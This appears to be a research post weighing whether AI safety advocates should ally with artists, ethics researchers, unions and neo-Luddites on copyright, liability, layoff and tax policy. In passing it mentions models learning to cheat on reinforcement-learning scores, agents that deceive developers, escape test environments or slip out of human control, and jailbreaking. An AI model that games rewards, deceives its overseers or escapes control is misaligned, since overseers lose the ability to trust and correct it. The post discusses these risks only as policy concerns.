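The cap is the best targeted of the three. It would affect the largest training runs, which produce the most capable models, while a lot of safety research uses smaller or existing models. But researchers would keep finding better algorithms under a cap, and repealing it could release an overhang. One commenter quoted a warning from the safety researcher Rohin Shah that public pressure for such limits might bind only the companies that have safety teams, while others escape by saying that they just build powerful tools. A carefully written bill could avoid this by covering every company whose training runs exceed a certain size, whatever it calls its product.

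The opt-in bill is much harder to judge. It would make training more expensive. Casper argued that tighter copyright rules for image generators would cut the revenue of companies that are speeding up risky research and set a precedent for regulating other kinds of AI. Sevilla, who was undecided about opt-in rules, thought they might encourage businesses to build and sell good datasets. Chris Leong worried that copyright restrictions would slow responsible projects in Western countries without slowing less responsible ones elsewhere.

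An opt-in law also poses a risk that was harder to see in 2022. Companies now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as programming problems and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. This takes a lot of computing power but very little copyrighted work. The law would therefore mainly restrict the stage of training in which models learn to imitate people, and companies might respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which models sometimes learn to score well by cheating. If Pope is right that models acquire human values through imitation, this shift would make them less safe. This is only a guess about how companies would react, but it is the kind of concrete story Casper asked for.

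Labels would have little effect on safety. Sevilla rated them slightly good for it and noted that people in AI safety had already argued for them. Safety advocates could therefore easily cooperate with artists on labels, but would gain little from it. The cap on computing power for training runs would matter far more to safety advocates, but it wouldn't help illustrators get paid. Data center moratoriums also restrict computing power, but they do so by limiting construction rather than training runs.

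### If very powerful AI is close

Barnett made one exception, for the case where very powerful AI was less than five years away. In that case, he wrote, there might be little to do except join "vaguely friendly groups" and help them pass badly designed regulations. He called this "desperate, but sensible", but he was a bit more optimistic about how much time was left.

Four years later, many forecasters are less optimistic. AI models can now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster nearly doubled the chance they give to AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15 percent to a bit below 30. A commenter on *Broad timelines* puts the chance of such automation at perhaps 25 percent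 within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The update's forecasters suspect that these estimates are too high.

Barnett never defined "very powerful AI". If an AI that can do all of AI research counts, the commenter's estimate implies an even chance that Barnett's exception applies today.

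Barnett's own views have moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 he wrote in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that society tends to regulate new technologies too heavily, so he hesitated to push for more regulation of AI. He later helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. This is hard to reconcile with his 2022 argument, which assumes that laws can change what kind of AI we get. Drago wrote his defense of differential technological development as a reply to the 2025 essay.

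Barnett has kept one part of the old argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) maintain that what an AI is trained on strongly predicts how it will behave, which is a reason to care about restrictions on data. But he no longer thinks that delay would do much for safety. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) supports speeding up AI because he thinks it is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that waiting would not meaningfully lower the risk. He would still accept a one-year delay if it cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. In a March 2026 comment, he added that general-purpose AI agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so removing the danger would make them less useful.

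None of these essays applies the five-year test. Most safety advocates reject the beliefs behind Barnett's current position, so it doesn't help them much in deciding whether his exception now covers them.

The exception also rested on the assumption that if AI came quickly, there would be no time to win regulation on safety grounds. He expected such chances only if AI was more than five years away, as more people came to see extinction as a real possibility. Those chances have come sooner. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws warn about models "going rogue". Fortune (2026) reported that in July, staff at several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, though they didn't ask any company to slow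 down yet. Safety advocates who think time is short can therefore campaign for what they want, and they have less reason to settle for an ally's bill that might do harm.

Short timelines also change which of an ally's bills are worth supporting. If the most important decisions about AI will come in the next five years, it matters less that a bad law could last for decades, but a law that takes effect slowly is also less useful. If Congress took three years to pass an opt-in rule and the courts took another three to settle what it meant, companies might build the systems that safety advocates fear before the rule had any effect.

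## Can AI safety and AI ethics advocates work together?

Unlike the artists in Barnett's example, many AI ethics researchers disagree with AI safety advocates themselves. They criticize the same companies and often ask for similar rules, but they think warnings about human extinction are wrong and that repeating them does harm. The two camps had argued for years with few people noticing before they fell out in public in March 2023 over the open letter that asked for a six-month pause.

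### The letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. It warned of "nonhuman minds" that might outsmart and replace people. It also asked for new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm AI causes, and watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic. It cited a dozen works in support, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that likened language models to parrots.

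Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) did not welcome the citation of their paper. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They thought talk of powerful digital minds encourages people to trust whatever a chatbot tells them, and makes the machine seem responsible for harm when its builders are. They also thought it distracts from what companies already do, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and a say for the people AI already affects, among them gig workers, artists and immigrants.

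They were unfair to write that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, since its signatories had raised propaganda and lost jobs as well as superhuman minds. Still, the pause would have done little for a gig worker. The systems hurting people were already on the market, and the pause did not cover those, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" and complained that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, who included Elon Musk's foundation.

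Both groups objected to the race to build ever larger models, but they disagreed about what was wrong with those models. The parrots paper is subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and the letter's signatories thought the next models would be too big.

### Harms, trust and capabilities

AI safety and AI ethics advocates disagree about which harms matter most, whom to trust, and how capable AI is. The disputes over harms and trust are bitter, but the dispute over capabilities is a bigger obstacle to an alliance.

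Bristow and colleagues trace part of the dispute over harms to moral philosophy. Safety advocates tend to count everyone equally, including people not yet born, so they look for whatever threatens the most people, whereas ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who are already badly off. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but object to the arithmetic behind longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose a project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If a trillion people might live in the future, the project saves a million lives on average, more than any campaign against a biased welfare algorithm could. But nobody can measure that one in a million, which is ultimately somebody's opinion.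 Müller and Spielkamp conclude that while such frameworks dominate, "genuine dialogue remains impossible".

This seems too gloomy, because safety advocates can make their case without counting unborn generations. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anyone who agrees can point to the danger to people alive now, including today's gig workers. The dispute over harms therefore depends heavily on what AI can do now or will soon be able to do.

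Müller and Spielkamp also describe a path to catastrophe that both camps could find plausible. On this path, human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and nobody responds in time to a larger threat. They complain that longtermists neglect this path because it is hard to model. Safety advocates could concede that point without giving up any of their own positions.

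Ethics researchers suspect that extinction warnings help AI companies. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the warnings could make the technology seem powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and could let executives call for rules on hypothetical systems while avoiding rules on the ones they sell. Timnit Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, similarly said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that tech leaders lobby for self-regulation so that courts won't hold them liable under existing laws. Safety advocates, meanwhile, resent critics who call their concerns pseudo-religious or trace them to eugenics without answering the arguments.

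Coxon's resignation counts against the idea that the warnings are only advertising. He criticized both Anthropic and OpenAI, denied that the fear was "a marketing stunt", and said many executives tone it down for the press. But a sincere warning can still help a company sell its product. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers want safety advocates to acknowledge this, whether or not the risk is real. Most safety groups could easily concede this, though it would be more awkward for those that take money from Anthropic.

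The dispute over capabilities is harder to set aside. At a state senate hearing on whether an AI agent should decide who gets disability benefits, an ethics researcher might testify that the agent makes serious mistakes and that its vendor has oversold it. A safety advocate might testify that such agents are improving so fast that officials could lose control of them. Both would want the senators to refuse the contract, but the safety advocate's testimony would suggest that the vendor may have undersold the agent. Outside the hearing room, too, safety advocates' warnings about a new model add to the hype that ethics researchers are trying to reduce, and ethics researchers' debunking makes those warnings sound foolish.

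Futerman, arguing for a coalition, tries to get around this problem by blaming the companies in either event. Another way around it is to recognize that a system can be both capable and unreliable. An agent that can do a full day of programming and sometimes cheats is more worrying than one that can't program at all. The two witnesses could honestly agree that the state shouldn't hand benefits decisions to a system whose behavior its makers can't predict. This would also support testing and audits, but not a pause justified by the danger of superintelligence, because an ethics researcher who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would have to endorse a claim they reject.

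### Have ethics researchers changed their view of AI?

The best-known ethics advocates haven't. In the October 2026 interview, Gebru still described AI systems as faulty and unreliable, and called claims of existential risk overblown. A month later she was the guest on *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, a podcast episode in which the host, Duran (2026), asked whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme to seize resources and consolidate power. Emily Bender, the linguist who was lead author of the parrots paper, goes further, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that the term does not refer to any coherent set of current or near-future technologies.

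No test result could refute Bender's point about the term, but some of the sceptics' older predictions were testable and have failed. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* discusses an earlier paper, co-written by Bender, which claimed that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". A defender could reply that models are no longer "pure" because developers now train them on much more than predicting text. This may save the theory, but it doesn't much help anyone who used the theory to predict what AI products could do. The same post suggests that sceptics have been moving from claims about what models can do toward what people should do. If so, that would help an alliance, because someone can oppose automated welfare decisions however good the model gets.

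Ethics as a research field has changed more than its most famous members have. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, collected up to July 2025. They found that ethics researchers had begun to study misuse, including cyberattacks and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Most of this work dates from 2024 or later. They also used software to compare the meaning of titles and abstracts, and found that the two fields were growing more alike, with safety papers moving toward ethics papers rather than the reverse. Some of this similarity may exist only because researchers in both fields now write with the same AI tools. A researcher can also study jailbreaking without believing that AI will escape human control.

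### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The editors of *Nature* agreed with Gebru and colleagues, and in 2023 urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public debate about risk, disputes that demand. At the time, neither side had much evidence on whether extinction warnings made people care less about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat, another read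 about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep them consistent.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much impact they would have. The table gives the main effects of reading the extinction headlines. The p-values are adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses at once, and a value below 0.05 is usually taken as evidence of a real effect.

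| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
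| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Five of the six ratings for immediate harm rose, though only one increase was statistically significant. They should have fallen if extinction warnings distracted people. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and a ten-point version of the question gave a weaker result. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

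The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 was larger and found no such drop, but it had no British participants, so it couldn't rule out an effect specific to Britain.

The experiments also test only part of the complaint. Reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage, and participants could rate both extinction and bias highly, whereas a legislator with one free afternoon for a hearing has to choose what to cover. Bristow and colleagues describe the complaint as mainly that extinction talk diverts regulators, academics and funders, but Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public on an online panel. Hoes stated the conclusion carefully in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

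It is harder to study whether AI safety takes funding from AI ethics, because someone has to work out where the money would otherwise have gone. Müller and Spielkamp note that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. But the foundation grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, so without AI safety it might have spent more on global health, and ethics researchers might have received none of the money. Müller and Spielkamp's complaint is more convincing when applied to legislators' time.

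There is some evidence that concern about one kind of harm can increase support for action on another. *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI* describes an experiment in which people who first answered questions about AI safety were more supportive of policies against AI bias. Asking about bias first had no significant effect on support for AI safety policies.

### Between the camps

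Talk of two camps leaves out many people a coalition might recruit. Bristow and colleagues mention security professionals, open-source developers and people outside wealthy countries, whose views often fit neither stereotype. They think people who break with their own side are especially useful, such as ethics researchers who admit that some of the excitement about AI is justified, and safety researchers who ask colleagues to stop quoting "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability of catastrophe.

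However, few researchers connect the two fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences. It found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 percent of the papers provided more than 85 percent of the links between the fields. When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors from the data, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 91 percent. But the fields are less separate than these figures suggest. The researchers sorted papers by keyword, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

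Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the camps work on shared problems without first trying to reconcile their philosophies. One such problem is that nobody can fully explain why a model does what it does. An ethics researcher wants an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can use to appeal, while a safety researcher wants to look inside the model to check whether it is deceiving its developers. Both might need a law that gives outsiders access to the model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against superficial cooperation, in which the camps share a conference but hold separate panels and never discuss their disagreements.

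Some critics would go further than most safety advocates in banning AI, for different reasons. In Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, human rights advocates call for a "neo-Luddite" approach, a term from a 1990 manifesto by Chellis Glendinning. They reject the idea that AI's spread is inevitable. They want governments to ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition that disproportionately affects marginalized groups, and people to have a right to refuse to be turned into data. They think existing human rights law, properly enforced, would cover most of this. They also call "AI safety", as people now use the term, a distraction from AI's unequal effects.

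A safety advocate could still work with them on some things. They want companies to assess an AI system's effects on human rights from the design stage onward and to discontinue the system if necessary. Tests for dangerous capabilities could become part of that process. They cite a UN resolution that asks countries to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and a system that nobody can control would presumably fail that standard too. They also quote with approval a proposal, supported by Gebru, for small, community-controlled AI models that each do a specific task. Companies that built only those would not be building superintelligence. But bans on particular uses wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model and keeping it in the lab.

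### What they have backed together

The camps began to cooperate within months of the quarrel. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, proposed three US policies in a joint letter to address both present harms and emerging threats. Bristow and colleagues point to other letters with support from both camps. These were separate calls to include general-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act, restrict deepfakes made without consent, and give legal protection to independent researchers who test AI models.

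Since then, both sides have opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. The AI Now Institute and the safety groups both did so in 2025, each to protect different state laws. Legal scholars call agreement on a policy for different reasons an "incompletely theorized agreement."

The Future of Life Institute has also changed what it asks for. Its Statement on Superintelligence, from September 2025, has more than 134,000 signatures and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Requiring public support partly answers the 2023 complaint that a few privileged people were deciding for everyone else, but it doesn't address the dispute over capabilities. Someone who thinks superintelligence is imaginary might see no harm in banning it, but signing would lend credibility to AI companies' claim that they can build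 it.

Other policies divide the camps. Both study models whose weights anyone can download, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers mostly examine how people could misuse them, while ethics researchers focus more on accountability. A commenter on *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI* noted that many safety analysts used to want only a few companies at the frontier, so that they would race less. Ethics researchers who fear concentrated power would want more companies there. The commenter also mentioned proposals to keep advanced chip production out of developing countries.

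Liability is more promising. The signatories of the pause letter wanted it, human rights advocates want it, and Gebru wants courts to apply existing laws. A plaintiff harmed by a chatbot doesn't have to prove whether it is intelligent. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, so liability can deter the catastrophes that safety advocates worry about only if companies expect to be around to pay damages.

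## How far do artists, unions and neo-Luddites want what safety advocates want?

When Barnett warned safety advocates in 2022 against adopting artists' policies, he could only speculate about what those policies might do. Since then, artists and publishers have sued most of the leading AI companies, unions have backed bills to tax automation, and one frontier company has agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. None of this has visibly slowed frontier AI. Some of these groups' demands would help prevent a catastrophe, but the groups seldom push those demands hardest.

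### What artists and rights holders ask for

Besides consent and payment, artists generally want AI companies to disclose what they trained on. An illustrator can't refuse permission or send a bill if she doesn't know that a company has her pictures. In Britain, more than 10,000 people have signed Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asks the government to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they trained on, in enough detail for creators to enforce their rights and negotiate licenses. Phelan adds that this "isn't about rejecting technology". Actors and musicians also want control over digital replicas, AI copies of their faces and voices.

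In a New York lawsuit, The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of illegally copying their work. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guilds, and associations of newspapers, book publishers and record labels support the plaintiffs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, library associations and technology trade groups support the companies. The US government does too, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

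Some writers side with OpenAI too. Authors Alliance filed a brief for the company, and the group's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticized a ruling against another AI developer.

Individual artists and large rights holders also want different things. A publisher or record label owns a catalog that AI companies might license. The trade group Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its brief that "robust licensing markets for AI training exist", so companies that copy without paying deprive owners of fees they could have earned. An owner willing to license gains when companies train more models, as long as they pay. An illustrator with a few hundred pictures has little to sell, and a small fee won't replace the commissions she loses to an image generator. She may want to refuse to license her work at all. Artists can also need protection from large rights holders. SAG-AFTRA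 went on strike against the film studios in 2023, partly to stop them from reusing actors' digital replicas without consent.

The illustrator would make a better ally for someone who wants to halt frontier development, but the publishers have the lawyers and lobbyists.

### What the courts have decided

American copyright law allows some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies say training is fair use because a model learns from works rather than reproducing them.

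The first major rulings on generative AI came in June 2025. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought legally but could not rely on fair use to build a library of pirated ones, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Meta won a similar case that month, largely because the authors suing it had offered little evidence that its models hurt their sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both decisions depended on the facts of each case and left the broader fair-use question open.

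Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion instead of going to trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the terms. Before fees and costs, the settlement pays about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, shared between authors and publishers. Owners had claimed more than 91 percent of the books by April 2026. But the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, and the court rejected objections from writers whose books were unregistered. The artists who protested on ArtStation will get nothing for their portfolios. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls the settlement the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit and reports that several people have appealed.

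The settlement did not stop Anthropic from training on books. It resolved only claims about past copying, and Alsup had already shown the company a cheaper way to continue, which was to buy used paperbacks for a few dollars each. The money was not a serious obstacle either. Anthropic signed the preliminary agreement in August 2025 and announced early the next month that it had raised $13 billion.

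METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic for several months to make a rough estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the pace on well-specified tasks in October 2026 was probably about twice what it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic might have improved its models even faster if it had kept the $1.5 billion, but any such effect is too small to see.

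In September 2026 ROSS Intelligence lost the first American appeal about AI training, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). Its contractors had copied headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points, from Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw, to write questions for training ROSS's legal search engine. The court held, in an opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves, that this was not fair use because ROSS copied the headnotes to build a direct competitor to Westlaw that served much the same purpose.

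ROSS was never a frontier company, and its product wrote no new text. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it shut down in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. The ruling therefore slowed no company directly. It could still matter, because the judges considered what the finished product was for, not only how it was trained. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test this reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. A newspaper could argue that a chatbot that summarizes the news competes with it much as ROSS competed with Westlaw.

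The OpenAI case is the most likely to affect frontier development, and the judge had not ruled by mid-November. Publishers in the case assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo. Damages would be about $8 billion at $750 a work, the usual statutory minimum, and more than $30 billion at the rate Anthropic paid. Many of the works might not qualify, and OpenAI might win outright, but damages this large could force even a very large company to delay some spending on chips.

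A narrower ruling against OpenAI might not restrict training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If the judge agreed, OpenAI would have to change how ChatGPT searches the web, but could keep training larger models.

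### The British dispute

The British government proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Paul McCartney and Elton John fought the plan, and the government dropped it (IBTimes UK, *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped*, 2026). Australia is now considering a similar exemption.

The artists' victory in Britain kept the existing law in place without adding to it. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the opt-out was no longer the government's preferred option. Seven months later Caroline Dinenage, the chair of the Commons culture committee, was still asking which minister was responsible for the subject. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would open a consultation on digital replicas that it had planned for the summer.

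British copyright law has limited reach. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. The High Court rejected most of Getty's other claims, and its appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

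In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) argues that countries with strict rules on training data lose the chance to develop models that understand their language and culture. Biga means this as a reason to avoid strict rules, but it should also discourage safety advocates who hope that data rules in Britain or Australia would slow frontier AI, because companies can train their models elsewhere.

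### What unions ask for

Unions worry more about what employers do with AI than about how companies build it. They want warning before employers replace people, a human accountable for decisions about discipline and dismissal, and a share of the money that automation saves.

The demand for warning has produced the most bills, though many only collect information. Members of Congress introduced six bills aimed at AI's effects on jobs in the year to March 2026. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research institute GovAI, finds that they mainly pay for better data and worker training. One of them, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). GovAI questions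 whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. An employer that buys new software and loses a big customer in the same month could blame either one for its layoffs.

Some state bills would do more. California's SB 951, according to a summary by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, would make employers give 90 days' notice before AI or other automation eliminates the jobs of 25 or more workers, or a quarter of the workforce. Companies with more than 100 employees also couldn't fire the affected workers without reasonable cause during the notice period. California's legislature passed a union-backed bill, the "No Robo Bosses" bill, that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

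The most ambitious proposal is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in August 2026. It would tax large AI companies to fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Two large unions support it, the American Federation of Teachers and AFSCME, which represents public employees. While unemployment is 5 percent or less, a company would pay 2 percent of the value of the tokens it sells (the small units of text that models process) or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is more. Both rates would increase as unemployment rises (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

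At the starting rates, the tax would hardly slow AI companies down. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe about $300 million, and it could pass some of that on to customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models. The tax might start to slow companies down if unemployment rose sharply, but by then they would already have built the systems replacing people.

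It also applies to the wrong activity for safety. A company that uses its own model to help design the next one makes no sale, so it would probably owe nothing for that use, although the bill covers some transactions between affiliated companies. METR thinks this use of AI in research now accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Safety advocates worry about it more than almost anything else a company does, because a model that improves its successors could leave people too little time to check them.

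A union can support a tax without wanting to stop AI. The American Federation of Teachers also uses money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to run a training academy for teachers.

### What neo-Luddites take from the Luddites

The original Luddites were skilled workers who objected to how their employers used machines. In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began in 1811, stocking makers had worked with knitting frames for generations. They opposed employers who used wide frames to make cheap, badly made stockings, cut pay below the customary rates and hired people who had never served an apprenticeship. They often spared the frames of employers who kept to the old terms. In Yorkshire, the men who finished woolen cloth by hand attacked machines that did the job with far fewer people. Parliament made breaking frames a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent thousands of troops to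 stop the attacks.

Today's neo-Luddites mostly take from this history the idea that people may judge a technology by who gains power from it. The human rights advocates who wrote in Just Security quote Chellis Glendinning's manifesto, which applauded the Luddites for opposing the "increasing amalgamation of power, resources, and wealth". Glendinning went much further than the stocking makers and called for dismantling nuclear, chemical and computer technologies altogether. The human rights advocates ask for less than Glendinning did, supporting bans on particular uses of AI and worker cooperatives for the people who label training data. They also ask what would happen if governments and companies spent their AI money on health and social programs instead.

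Safety advocates can agree with much of this, especially that nobody has to build a technology just because it is possible. But neo-Luddites mainly object to who controls the machines, while safety advocates worry that nobody will be able to. If a worker-owned cooperative trained a superintelligence and shared the profits fairly, it would address much of the neo-Luddite complaint without making the superintelligence any easier to control. Glendinning's program would prevent such a superintelligence by getting rid of computers, but hardly anyone in today's unions or artists' groups is asking for that.

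### The demands one at a time

Asking whether these groups are good allies in general is less useful than comparing what they ask for.

| Demand | Mainly from | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training data | Artists | Helps, if it covers more than copyrighted works |
| Liability for harm AI causes | Human rights advocates | Helps |
| Whistleblower protection | Unions, AI company staff | Helps |
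| Payment for training data | Rights holders | Little |
| Control of digital replicas | Actors, musicians | Little |
| Notice of AI layoffs | Unions | Little |
| Human review of dismissals | Unions | Little |
| Tax on AI sales | Unions | Little at 2 or 3 percent |
| Opt-in training data | Artists | Could help or harm |
| Public shares in AI companies | Left-wing populists | Could help or harm |

Of the artists' demands, disclosure of training data would help safety most, but a list of copyrighted works would give safety researchers only part of what they need. They would also want to know whether a model was trained on material about virology or hacking, and which tasks the company used for reinforcement learning. Such a list would leave out much of this, because the material isn't copyrighted or the company wrote it. A joint bill could require companies to disclose both.

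However, the artists' lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data. While courts are deciding whether training is fair use, a company that publishes a list of the works it used gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Companies might accept a rule that let them show the list to a regulator in confidence. That would satisfy many safety advocates, but it wouldn't tell an illustrator whether her pictures were on the list.

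Artists and safety advocates also want different kinds of liability. Artists sue over copying, and a company can solve that problem by buying the books or a license. Safety advocates want companies to be liable for what their systems do, whatever the training data was. Such a law would also help a worker fired or a patient misdiagnosed by a faulty program, so unions have good reason to support it. Irwin and colleagues think the Democrats' midterm victory has put such laws within reach.

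Whistleblower protection requires the least compromise. Unions have long defended workers from retaliation, and safety advocates want employees of AI companies to be able to report dangers that outsiders cannot see. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers who report either a violation of federal law or a serious danger to the public. It would cover a report that a model had escaped its test environment, as well as a complaint like that of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who told The New York Times in 2024 that the company had broken copyright law.

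Most of the demands in the middle of the table are worthwhile for other reasons but would neither help nor harm safety much. Human review of dismissals might get employers used to the idea that a person should be responsible for what software decides. Layoff reports would give the public better evidence of how fast AI is spreading, but neither measure would change how a company trains its next model.

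The last two demands could do harm. An opt-in rule could make models harder to align if companies responded by relying more on reinforcement learning. Public ownership could weaken support for a pause in frontier development. Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. According to Osmonbekov, Sam Altman agrees that the public should have a stake. If millions of voters depended on the dividends, a politician who wanted a pause would be asking them to give up income. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and politicians there rarely campaign against drilling. But a government that held half of a company's shares could replace a reckless board, so the effect would depend on who voted the shares.

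### Which safety groups have worked with them

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, observes that some people who fear extinction denounce AI's other opponents as Luddites, while some favor alliances of convenience. Landau-Taylor has little sympathy for either group and compares the Hollywood unions to longshoremen who oppose automated ports. The comparison fits the unions' wish to protect jobs, but not their demands for consent before AI is trained on performers' faces, which have no equivalent in port automation.

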